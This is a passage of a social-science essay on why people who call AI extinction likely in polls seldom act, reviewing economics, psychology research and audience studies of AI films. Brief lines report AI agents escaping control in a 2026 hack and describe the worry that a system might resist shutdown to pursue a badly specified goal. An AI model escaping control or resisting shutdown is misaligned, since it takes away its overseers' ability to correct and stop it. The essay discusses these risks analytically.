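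It is also doubtful that ordinary people behave as the theory requires. Someone who expects the world to end may prepare for the chance that it won't, since that is the only case in which she will have to repay her debts. Chow and colleagues allow for short-sighted households, but argue that rates would still adjust if professional investors saw the change coming. However, those investors would benefit from betting that rates will rise only if others became worried while there was still time to spend the winnings, and a sudden takeover by AI would leave no such time.

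A bigger obstacle to detecting the public's fears in bond yields is that their effect would be small. Suppose that the 27% of voters who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely all saw a risk of 1.4% a year, and that everybody had the same wealth. By a crude average, they would add about 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate. That would be very hard to detect, since real 30-year rates rose by about 2 points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In reality, wealthy investors also affect rates far more than people with little wealth do. Bond yields can therefore be evidence that investors don't widely expect explosive growth within a few years, but they can't show whether a quarter of Americans expect extinction.

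### Saving and study

Some people change their plans when they expect to die sooner. According to Chow and colleagues, a few studies found that during the Cold War, Americans saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely, though they consider this literature severely limited. They put more weight on studies of individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned later.

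In these cases the danger was personal, and the news came from a doctor or a researcher. Someone who takes a warning about AI as seriously as a genetic test result might make similar changes. But people with the Huntington's gene are almost certain to develop the disease, and few people who fear AI are nearly that sure of harm.

A smaller risk justifies much smaller changes. Suppose the voter with the 1.4% yearly risk is 37 and plans to retire at 67. By her estimate, there is about a 35% chance of extinction before then. If her employer matches every dollar she pays into her pension, each dollar is still worth about $1.30 to her on average, before any investment growth, and she will badly need the money if humanity survives. She should keep paying in, and doing so wouldn't prove that she disbelieves her own estimate.

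The same goes for a student who fears AI and finishes her degree. Dropping out makes sense only if she is fairly sure of an early disaster. A student who drops out because she thinks no employer will need her is acting on a more immediate harm, job loss. None of the surveys above recorded both how likely people thought extinction was and what they saved or studied, so they can't show whether people who think it likely behave differently.

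### Careers, donations and willingness to pay

People who think the risk is high would be the most informative group to study, but the best-known evidence about them is anecdotal. Jacob Coxon, for example, quit Anthropic and pledged his equity. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. Coxon's choice was costly, while Christiano's investment could make him rich. Neither case shows how common such behaviour is, because researchers who are equally frightened but stay rarely make the news. Staying doesn't prove that someone doubts the risk, since some people take jobs at AI laboratories because they hope to make the technology safer.

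Chow and colleagues suggest a stricter test for people who expect transformative AI soon, which is to borrow now and give the money to charity, for example to fund AI safety research. Few people are likely to pass it. Our 37-year-old would borrow only at a real interest rate below about 4.4%, and most unsecured loans cost far more. Only someone who expected disaster within a few years would find an ordinary bank loan attractive.

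Willingness to pay is the most direct way to put a price on the worry. American regulators usually value a prevented death at more than $10 million, a figure economists derive mainly from the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. At that rate, removing a 1.4% risk of death would be worth about $140,000 a year to our voter. She couldn't pay that much, and she can't buy protection from extinction for herself, but if she believes her estimate, she should at least accept a modest tax that would reduce the risk.

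Pollsters seldom ask people what they would give up to reduce the risk from AI. The closest question so far is from the 2025 Gallup survey, in which 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is a loss only to people who want faster AI, and Gallup didn't ask anyone to pay for it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, economists asked Americans whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another spill if it cost their household a stated sum in tax. A survey could do the same for AI by describing a programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, and telling some respondents it would cost them $20 a year and others $500. Their answers would still be hypothetical, but if support held up at $500, it would be harder to dismiss answers like "somewhat concerned" as politeness.

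## Theories of why stated belief may not lead to action

Economists, psychologists and anthropologists have several explanations for why someone might tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and then do nothing about it. Most of these come from work on voting, health campaigns, religion or climate change rather than AI. A full explanation would have to cover why people who expect extinction seem to take little action that requires money or effort, and why most of them also leave AI out of their top two issues, although ranking it higher would require neither.

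### One call among millions

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that citizens have little selfish reason to vote, or even to study the issues. One vote is very unlikely to change the result, so a voter's expected gain from helping to elect a better government is small. Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If campaigners win cleaner air, everybody breathes it, including people who never went to a meeting, so members of a large group are tempted to free-ride, or leave the work to others. Olson expected large groups to organise only if they could compel people to contribute or offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance. Small groups organise more easily because each member gets a large share of the gain.

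Everyone alive would benefit from preventing extinction, whether or not they helped, so the temptation to free-ride is strong. Nobody knows how much one phone call to a senator matters, but suppose, purely for illustration, that a million calls would together cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a billion per call. If a caller values her own life at $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, her call is worth one cent to her. If it takes twenty minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, it takes $10 of her time, a thousand times what it is worth to her. Yet with 8 billion people alive, the same call would save eight lives on average.

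A purely selfish person could therefore be certain about the danger and still reasonably decide not to call. With these numbers, though, even a weak altruist should call, because the call costs $10 and saves eight expected lives, or $1.25 per life. If a call cut the risk by only one in a quadrillion, the price would be $1.25 million per life, and most altruists would find better uses for their time. Whether it is selfish not to call depends on how much a call reduces the risk, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

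The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million figure to society as a whole, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly output per head. He also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If 260 million American adults each paid $1,000 for a programme that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would get $100,000 worth of safety from the programme, but only about 0.04 cents' worth from their own payment. Someone could therefore consistently vote for a compulsory $1,000 tax and refuse to donate a dollar. That fits a public in which most people want the government to regulate AI but most don't campaign for it.

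The best-known objection to Olson's theory is that tens of millions of Americans vote in elections that their own ballots will almost certainly not decide. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a sense of civic duty to the calculation of whether to vote. This accounts for turnout, but the theory can then predict who will act only if we know who feels that duty. Olson's theory fits votes on local data centres better, because the group is a single town and each member has a power bill at stake.

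Free riding also can't explain why people rank AI below other issues in polls, since nobody saves time or money by telling a pollster that groceries matter more. Downs's idea of rational ignorance offers a partial explanation. A voter who can't affect AI policy has no reason to study it, so she may believe AI could kill us without ever forming an opinion about what Congress should do. If she thinks of her top issues as the ones she has opinions about, AI won't be among them.

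### Fear without a remedy

Kim Witte, who studied health communication, published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some frightening health campaigns fail. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor, they ignore the warning. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they are confident enough in the action, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting a test. If their fear outweighs that confidence, they try to control the fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the campaign is manipulating them.

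Warnings about AI often don't suggest anything people can do. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said there was nothing he could do, and the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed in 2024 rated individual citizens well below governments in their ability to make a difference. Witte's model, unlike free riding, predicts that frightened people who feel powerless will start to deny the danger. If so, three years of warnings should have reduced belief in it, but about as many Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in 2026 as in 2023 that AI could end in catastrophe. Some people may have become convinced while others stopped believing, which would keep the total steady, but there is no sign of widespread denial.

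Research on fear appeals supports only half of the model. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues pooled results from 127 papers, most of them about health. Frightening messages worked on average, and they worked better when they told people that the recommended action would succeed. But the researchers found no conditions in which fear made people behave worse. Fear also did more to encourage one-off acts than repeated ones, so it might get someone to vote or ring a senator even if it couldn't get her to give up a useful tool for years.

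People may not need a strong sense of efficacy to give support that takes little effort. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people judged the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found that those who perceived a greater threat were more willing to have the government fund research to reduce it. This held for both threats after controlling for views on efficacy, politics and other factors. If the same is true of AI, worried people would probably favour regulation whether or not they feel powerless. Feeling powerless would matter more when they are asked to act themselves.

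### Beliefs that people only talk about

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs, most fully in a 1997 paper. In his account, intuitive beliefs come from perception and automatic inference, while a reflective belief is embedded in another thought, such as "experts say that" or "it is true that". The website Cognition and Culture illustrates this with the statement that bulls are cucumbers. Someone who sincerely says so probably has in mind "it is true that bulls are cucumbers", and won't put bulls in a salad.

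The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier illustrates this with a rumour that spread online in 2016, which claimed that leading Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. Polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it. One of them, Edgar Maddison Welch, went there with a rifle to free the children. Others left the restaurant one-star reviews. Most people who really thought that children were locked in a basement would do more than write a bad review, so Mercier infers that nearly all the believers, unlike Welch, held the story reflectively.

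*Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) argues that most widespread false beliefs are held reflectively and seldom lead directly to costly acts. It also notes that different cultures justify similar behaviour with different false beliefs, which suggests that the behaviour often comes first. The belief that AI threatens extinction may be true, but people can hold true beliefs reflectively too. If the behaviour comes first here as well, some people may have adopted the extinction argument because they already disliked technology companies. Their actions would then follow from that dislike, and they might oppose a data centre without thinking about rogue AI.

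Mercier (2017) reviewed evidence on religion, propaganda, advertising and rumours, and concluded that persuasion is much weaker than most people suppose, and that people are even less likely to accept a belief if it would lead them to make sacrifices. The claim that AI could end humanity may have won wide agreement within months of ChatGPT's launch because agreeing committed nobody to anything. If so, agreement should fall when pollsters tie it to a sacrifice, such as higher taxes. A fall would not prove this explanation, though, because some people who sincerely fear AI also dislike taxes.

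In a 2014 paper on religion, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguished factual belief from what he called religious credence. A factual belief guides a person in every setting, supports her other inferences and gives way to contrary evidence. A credence guides her mainly in certain settings, such as a church or a festival, and forms part of how she sees herself. Someone with a credence about AI might speak passionately at a meeting about extinction and take out a thirty-year mortgage the next morning without noticing any conflict. Religious people also fast, give away a tenth of their income and sometimes die for their faith, so a credence can lead to great sacrifices if a community expects them. Believers in AI extinction have few such communities outside the field.

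It is also unclear why a belief that people learned from experts should fail to guide them. People cannot see or smell carbon monoxide, and most know of it only because somebody told them, but millions have bought detectors. Some smokers quit because of statistics they have never checked. So a reflective belief can lead to action when the remedy is cheap and works, which again makes efficacy the explanation. The reflective-belief account also risks being circular, because if the only sign that a belief is reflective is that nobody acts on it, calling it reflective does not explain the inaction. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as whether a believer is surprised when someone points out what her belief implies for her pension.

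The philosophy paper *Belief* objects more broadly to accounts that reduce belief to guarding against bad information or signalling loyalty. It argues that people are remarkably gullible but also reject implausible claims and update many of their beliefs in line with the evidence. The same poll answer about AI may therefore come from different mental processes in different people. Sperber's distinction probably describes some of the 27% who call extinction likely, but there is no good estimate of how many.

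### Dread, distance and attention

Psychologists also have theories about which dangers alarm people. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two groups of qualities stood out. One, dread, covers dangers that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond control. The other, unknown risk, covers those that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Accidents at nuclear reactors scored high on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted it regulated.

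Extinction by AI would presumably score high on both too, so Slovic's work predicts strong demand for rules, which is what the polls find. It doesn't predict that people would rank AI below the price of petrol. *Credible Threat* suggests one reason they do, which is that something can be dreadful and still seem like a problem for later. The study found much the same two groups of qualities, but how soon the consequences would arrive fitted poorly into either.

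Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's theory of psychological distance holds that people think abstractly about things that are far off in time or space, happen to strangers or seem improbable, and concretely about things that are close. Their 2010 account links abstract thinking to broad aims and concrete thinking to practical steps. A risk of extinction by 2076 is distant in most of these ways, so the theory implies that people will support preventing it in principle but spend their time on whatever is due this week. Schubert and colleagues left open whether such distance puts people in a different frame of mind when they think about humanity's future.

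Some support for the theory comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and two co-authors from other organisations. The paper reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then jumped when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The paper attributes the jump to how easily parents can imagine losing a child. But searches also follow the volume of news coverage, so the jump may partly reflect how many newspapers ran the story.

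Bringing a danger closer doesn't reliably change behaviour. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of climate research, reports that people who have lived through floods or heatwaves tend to see climate change as more immediate and more serious. But the effect on beliefs is small on average, and it often doesn't carry over into behaviour or support for climate policy. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, includes the claim that people are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was not a catastrophe, but AI agents did escape control, and stated concern about AI stayed about the same afterwards.

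In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so that when one worry grows, others shrink. Early evidence came from Argentine farmers, who were less concerned about politics when they were more concerned about climate. After the 2008 recession, concern about climate change also fell in Britain and the United States. The theory would explain why a public worried about rent and the war with Iran had little worry left for AI.

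The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose Covid-19. But the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half.

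*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern across the United States, Italy and China. As worry about the pandemic grew, people paid less attention to climate change but worried about it no less. The study is some of the best evidence against Weber's hypothesis in its original form, and Weber was one of the researchers. War does not seem to displace worry about climate change either. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that fear of climate change rose in 19 European Union countries between January and autumn 2022. However, Europe had an exceptionally hot summer that year, which may have hidden a small fall in worry due to the war.

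By contrast, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged. This pattern was strongest in 2020. Tweets show only what people chose to say in public, so someone who tweeted calmly about the climate during the pandemic may have been just as worried as before.

The theory that people have a finite pool of attention fits the polls on AI quite well. It predicts that answers to questions about worry will stay steady, because the question briefly draws people's attention to AI, and that AI will place low in rankings, where it competes with everything else on their minds. It also predicts that AI would rise in the rankings if prices settled and the war ended, even if nobody became more afraid. It explains behaviour less well, because people spend money on dangers they rarely think about,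 such as house fires.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction put people off because they are reminders of death. They draw on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their culture's values and their own self-esteem. A reminder of death should make them more defensive and hostile to anyone who challenges their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people will dismiss a blunt message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and suggest that AI safety campaigners are unusual in being able to face such a message.

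In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, usually dental pain. After a short distraction, American participants rate the writer of an essay that criticises the United States. Those who wrote about death are expected to judge the writer more harshly. A review of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

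Later attempts have mostly failed to reproduce the mortality salience effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) repeated a classic version of the experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers, but neither group of laboratories found the effect. The pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) concluded that the data were evidence against an effect, not merely inconclusive. The study ran from September 2016 to May 2017, an awkward time because of Donald Trump's election, and one of the original researchers said they would not have run it then.

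*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five more failed replications, and one of the studies dealt directly with extinction. Besides the usual tasks, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Their responses did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. The groups were small, though, and one follow-up analysis found that people who wrote about the end of the world were harsher towards the essay's author than those who wrote about their own death. That result only just reached significance, and with so many analyses it could easily be chance.

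Reviews of the whole literature are slightly more favourable to the theory. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) covered between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and concluded that some real effects probably exist but many individual results may be spurious. It advised researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier figure. A study needs roughly 240 participants for a good chance of detecting an effect that small, compared with about 60 for one of 0.35. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) calls the review a possible "nail in the coffin". Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, had already found that a moderate effect could disappear once they corrected for unpublished null results.

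Writing about death makes people think of it only slightly more afterwards. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants filled in missing letters to make words, six of which could be related to death, such as "coffin". People who had just written about dying produced on average 0.17 more of those words than people who had written about dental pain. They produced more straight after writing than after a delay, which counts against the idea that people push thoughts of death away at first, the part of the theory closest to what Trippenbach and colleagues need.

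People may still dislike hearing about extinction. They often avoid bad news for ordinary reasons; most people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, choose not to take the genetic test. But avoidance doesn't explain the polls well, because people who couldn't bear the subject would probably say that extinction was unlikely or that they didn't know, rather than call it likely and then stop thinking about it.

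Some people who hear the argument at length become more worried. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard talk and discussion estimated the existential risk from advanced AI if its development went ahead unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and the estimates of those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed most. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to come, and its starting estimate was far above the public's, so we can infer little from the study about people who would have stayed away because of the event's title.

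### Underestimating rapid growth

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of rapidly rising numbers and asked them to continue it, and most guesses were far too low. Suppose the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every six months. After three years it will be 64 times as long, but someone who expects each half-year to add the same amount as the first will expect only 7 times. Such a person may think dangerous AI is decades away and find a scenario of rapid progress implausible.

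Correcting people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth can change their opinions. In 2020 Joris Lammers and his colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast the coronavirus was spreading, and that those who learned to avoid this mistake were more in favour of social distancing. A similar lesson might raise people's estimates of how soon AI will become dangerous. But someone can doubt that AI will keep improving at its recent pace without making this mistake, since exponential growth never lasts forever. This bias also mainly explains why people think extinction is unlikely or far off, so it can't explain why someone who already puts the chance above half doesn't act.

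### What other people seem to think

Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke. People who aren't sure whether something is an emergency watch how others react, and everyone can look calm while privately worrying. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but think that most of the others don't.

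Someone who fears AI may wrongly assume that her colleagues don't, because she sees them using chatbots and paying into pensions. They may make the same mistake about her. This could make extinction seem slightly embarrassing to bring up, which would help to explain why so few people name AI unprompted. There is good evidence that people make this kind of mistake about climate change. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

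The only direct evidence on AI extinction doesn't support the idea that believers feel alone. Americans whom Rethink Priorities surveyed in April 2023 overestimated how many others thought extinction likely, though this may be mostly because people tend to overestimate small percentages. Most people may instead want strict rules on AI without realising that their neighbours do too, as happens with climate policy.

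Trust in the authorities may also keep worried people from acting. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that when people know little about a hazard, their judgement of it depends largely on whether they trust the authorities in charge of it. A worried voter who assumes that scientists and regulators will deal with the risks of AI sees no need to act. But few Americans seem to trust the authorities that much, since many told pollsters in 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

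Trust may affect worry more than it affects action. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Optimists were more common among better-off people, who also tend to trust institutions more. The researchers suggest that people who feel the system has failed them see AI as part of it. Distrust could also lead to inaction, since people may see little point in calling a senator they expect to ignore them. If both high and low trust lead to inaction, the explanation is hard to test unless researchers ask separately whether people expect the government to act and whether they think it would respond to them.

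### Telling the theories apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they often lead to the same prediction. For example, telling someone that her call to a senator would make a difference might reduce both her sense of powerlessness and her reason to free-ride. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to start with people who say extinction is likely, change one thing at a time, and record an action, such as calling a senator at the end of the survey.

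| Explanation | What should make more believers act | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | A scheme that binds everyone, such as a tax | As many people donate $100 as vote for a $100 tax |
| Fear without efficacy | A warning that comes with a specific step likely to work | The warning alone produces as many calls as the warning with the step |
| Reflective belief | Little, as long as the act remains costly | Believers pay as much to reduce this risk as they pay to reduce others they consider equally likely |
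| Religious credence | An audience of fellow believers | Believers give as much in private as in front of the group |
| Psychological distance | An earlier date for the same probability | People who expect extinction within 10 years act no more than people who expect it within 50 |
| Finite attention | Relief from competing problems, such as a war or rising prices | AI's rank stays the same when those problems fade |
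| Mortality avoidance | A warning about losing control of AI that doesn't mention death | As many people finish reading a warning about extinction as finish one that leaves out death |
| Exponential growth bias | A short lesson in how doubling works | People predict growth correctly after the lesson, but neither their estimates of the risk nor their actions change |
| Pluralistic ignorance | The true share of Americans who want strict rules on AI | People already guess that share correctly |
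| Trust in authorities | News that regulators have failed | Believers who trust the government act as often as those who don't |

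## Films and novels about AI: what studies of their audiences find

Fiction may also help to explain why people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity and then do nothing about it. Films showed the public hostile machines decades before ChatGPT, and people may find it hard to act on a danger they first saw as entertainment. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with surveys, interviews and a few experiments. Most measured attitudes to robots, to AI in general or to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They did not record what viewers went on to do, so their work is better evidence about worry than about action.

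### Servants and rebels

Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, trace stories about intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC. In it, the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can think, speak and do skilled work, and they help him in his forge. Over the centuries, fantasies of trustworthy mechanical helpers gave way to fears of creatures that might replace humanity.

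The two researchers also surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Dihal sorts their contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear, and treats control over the machines as the link between hope and fear. The last column of the table below gives a well-known story for each pair.

| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
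|---|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity | "San Junipero", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which two dead lovers live on in a simulation |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant | *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything for idle humans |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing each other | *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system |
| Power over others | AI turning against its makers | *The Terminator*, in which a defence system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity |

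The last pair supplies the plots that people usually mean when they mention AI films. Many are slave revolts, which give the machines a motive that an audience can follow. In *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner*, people manufacture workers, deny them freedom and then suffer for it. Researchers who warn about losing control of AI usually describe something without a grievance, such as a system that pursues a badly specified goal and resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal. A viewer who learned about the danger from films might reasonably conclude that an AI such as ChatGPT is safe because it isn't angry.

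Some fictional machines are friendly, such as the android Data in *Star Trek* and the robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, who wants only to be loved. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) noted that scholars had the impression that menacing machines overshadowed friendly ones but had not systematically counted either kind.

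### What the plots leave out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a film in which everybody dies at once, without warning or resistance, would make a poor story. He argued that people therefore overrate dangers that make good plots and underrate those that don't, an error he called good-story bias. In *The Terminator* the survivors fight back for years. Viewers who expect a war between humans and robots may not recognise a warning about something quicker and more one-sided.

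Vicsek and Pinter (2026) argue in *Envisioning AI futures* that ordinary harms, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation, have no stories as vivid as those about a machine uprising.

Fiction about AI rarely features politics. The heroes of *Terminator 2* try to prevent the catastrophe by blowing up the laboratory that would have developed Skynet. Few blockbusters are about a safety inspector or a treaty negotiation, so frightened viewers don't see anyone do something they could do themselves. Fiction may therefore make people more afraid without making them feel more able to act.

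Bleak stories don't necessarily make people feel powerless. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, though not about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but showed no sign of reducing their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. Saying in a questionnaire that a rebellion is justified doesn't mean that someone would join one.

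### Showing people a film

Randomly assigning people to films is the cleanest way to measure a film's effect. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, mostly women in their early twenties, to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which a service robot befriends an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about three journalists who set out to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both films came out in 2012 and run for just under an hour and a half, and viewers found them equally absorbing.

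Afterwards, the students who had watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for old people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But straight after the film they scored only 0.16 points higher on willingness to use a robot themselves or get one for a relative, and with so few people the true effect could be anything from a third of a point lower to two-thirds of a point higher.

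Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own lives, and those students were more willing to use one. They estimated that this route raised willingness by 0.30 points. Since the whole effect was only 0.16, something else must have lowered willingness, and they suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also put people off. The later steps are only correlations, because the researchers could choose what students watched but not how they felt about robots. They measured the sense of fit partly by whether students agreed that using service robots to support old people "is in line with my principles", and anyone willing to use such a robot would almost have to agree with that.

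The robot in the film was friendly, and the researchers accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had more negative results. If frightening films work the same way, they would leave people with a vivid picture of rogue AI but hardly any more desire to act on it. That is a guess from one small experiment, but it matches the pattern in the polls.

### Reminding people of films they have seen

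Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans on the website Good Authority. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and television series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first. If thinking about *The Terminator* turned people against such weapons, that half should have been more opposed.

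The difference between the two halves of the experiment was too small to rule out chance. But with 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 9 percentage points. Young and Carpenter also found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not make people more hostile to them.

In one experiment, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first increased that opposition, but only among the most avid fans. The order of the questions was random, so being reminded of the films probably caused the increase. But if fans made up a tenth of the sample, only about 50 of them answered in each order, and effects found in groups that small are often exaggerated. A reminder is also much weaker than a film, so the experiment can't show what the fans would have thought had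 they never seen such films.

When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike autonomous weapons because of what the weapons would do. That is plausible, but people are poor judges of where their opinions come from, so science fiction may still have influenced them.

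Carpenter had tested the label "killer robots" on its own in 2013, during a campaign to ban autonomous weapons. In *Forbes*, Gregory McNeal had accused the campaigners of scare tactics for using it. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that YouGov had asked 1,000 US citizens about machines that choose their own targets. One question used "weapons" for half of the sample and "lethal robots" for the rest, and another used "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% were strongly opposed to the weapons, and most supported a ban campaign whichever name they read.

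One reader worried about the opposite danger, that a comic-book name would make a serious issue look silly. A reply in the comments, apparently from Carpenter, said that she had wanted to test both possibilities and found little sign of either. Campaigners had also told her that the name was mainly meant to attract journalists, and it seemed to have worked. Films may therefore influence which stories reach the public even if they don't change what people think of those stories.

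The test has a weakness that is hard to avoid. People who read about a machine that decides whom to kill may think of the Terminator whatever the pollster calls it, and both halves of the sample would then have had the same film in mind. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, asked a related question, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018): without science fiction's killer robots, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?" No experiment on today's Americans can answer that, because nearly all of them have heard of the Terminator.

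### Comparing people who watch different amounts

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) surveyed 287 people in 2010, 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. Respondents said which of 12 robot films they had seen and filled in an 11-item questionnaire that measures dislike of robots. People who had seen more of the films tended to dislike robots less. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

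We would expect the reverse if the films frightened people. Riek and colleagues also looked at each film separately. Viewers of three films with friendly robots (*Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*) had warmer attitudes, while seeing *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* made no significant difference. The results for the three friendly films are shaky. The researchers wrote that they had corrected for testing so many films, but their p-values match the uncorrected ones, and none of the three results would remain significant after a proper correction for 12 tests.

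Brewer and colleagues had a much better sample. NORC interviewed 1,936 American adults for them in March 2020 and 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. It first asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI. About 48% gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, or 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 3% spoke of AI taking over or ending the world. The answers were often a single word, so more people may have had the films in mind.

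Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention a film but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. After Brewer and colleagues controlled for education, party, religion and other characteristics, these viewers also had much the same attitudes to AI as everyone else, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Viewing did not predict how attitudes changed over the following six months either. The estimates imply that someone who watched science fiction nearly every day moved by between −0.12 and +0.24 points relative to someone who hardly watched it, so a large average effect is very unlikely. But many of the adults in the survey had been watching such films for decades, and if *The Terminator* changed their minds in 1984, that would not show up as a change in 2020.

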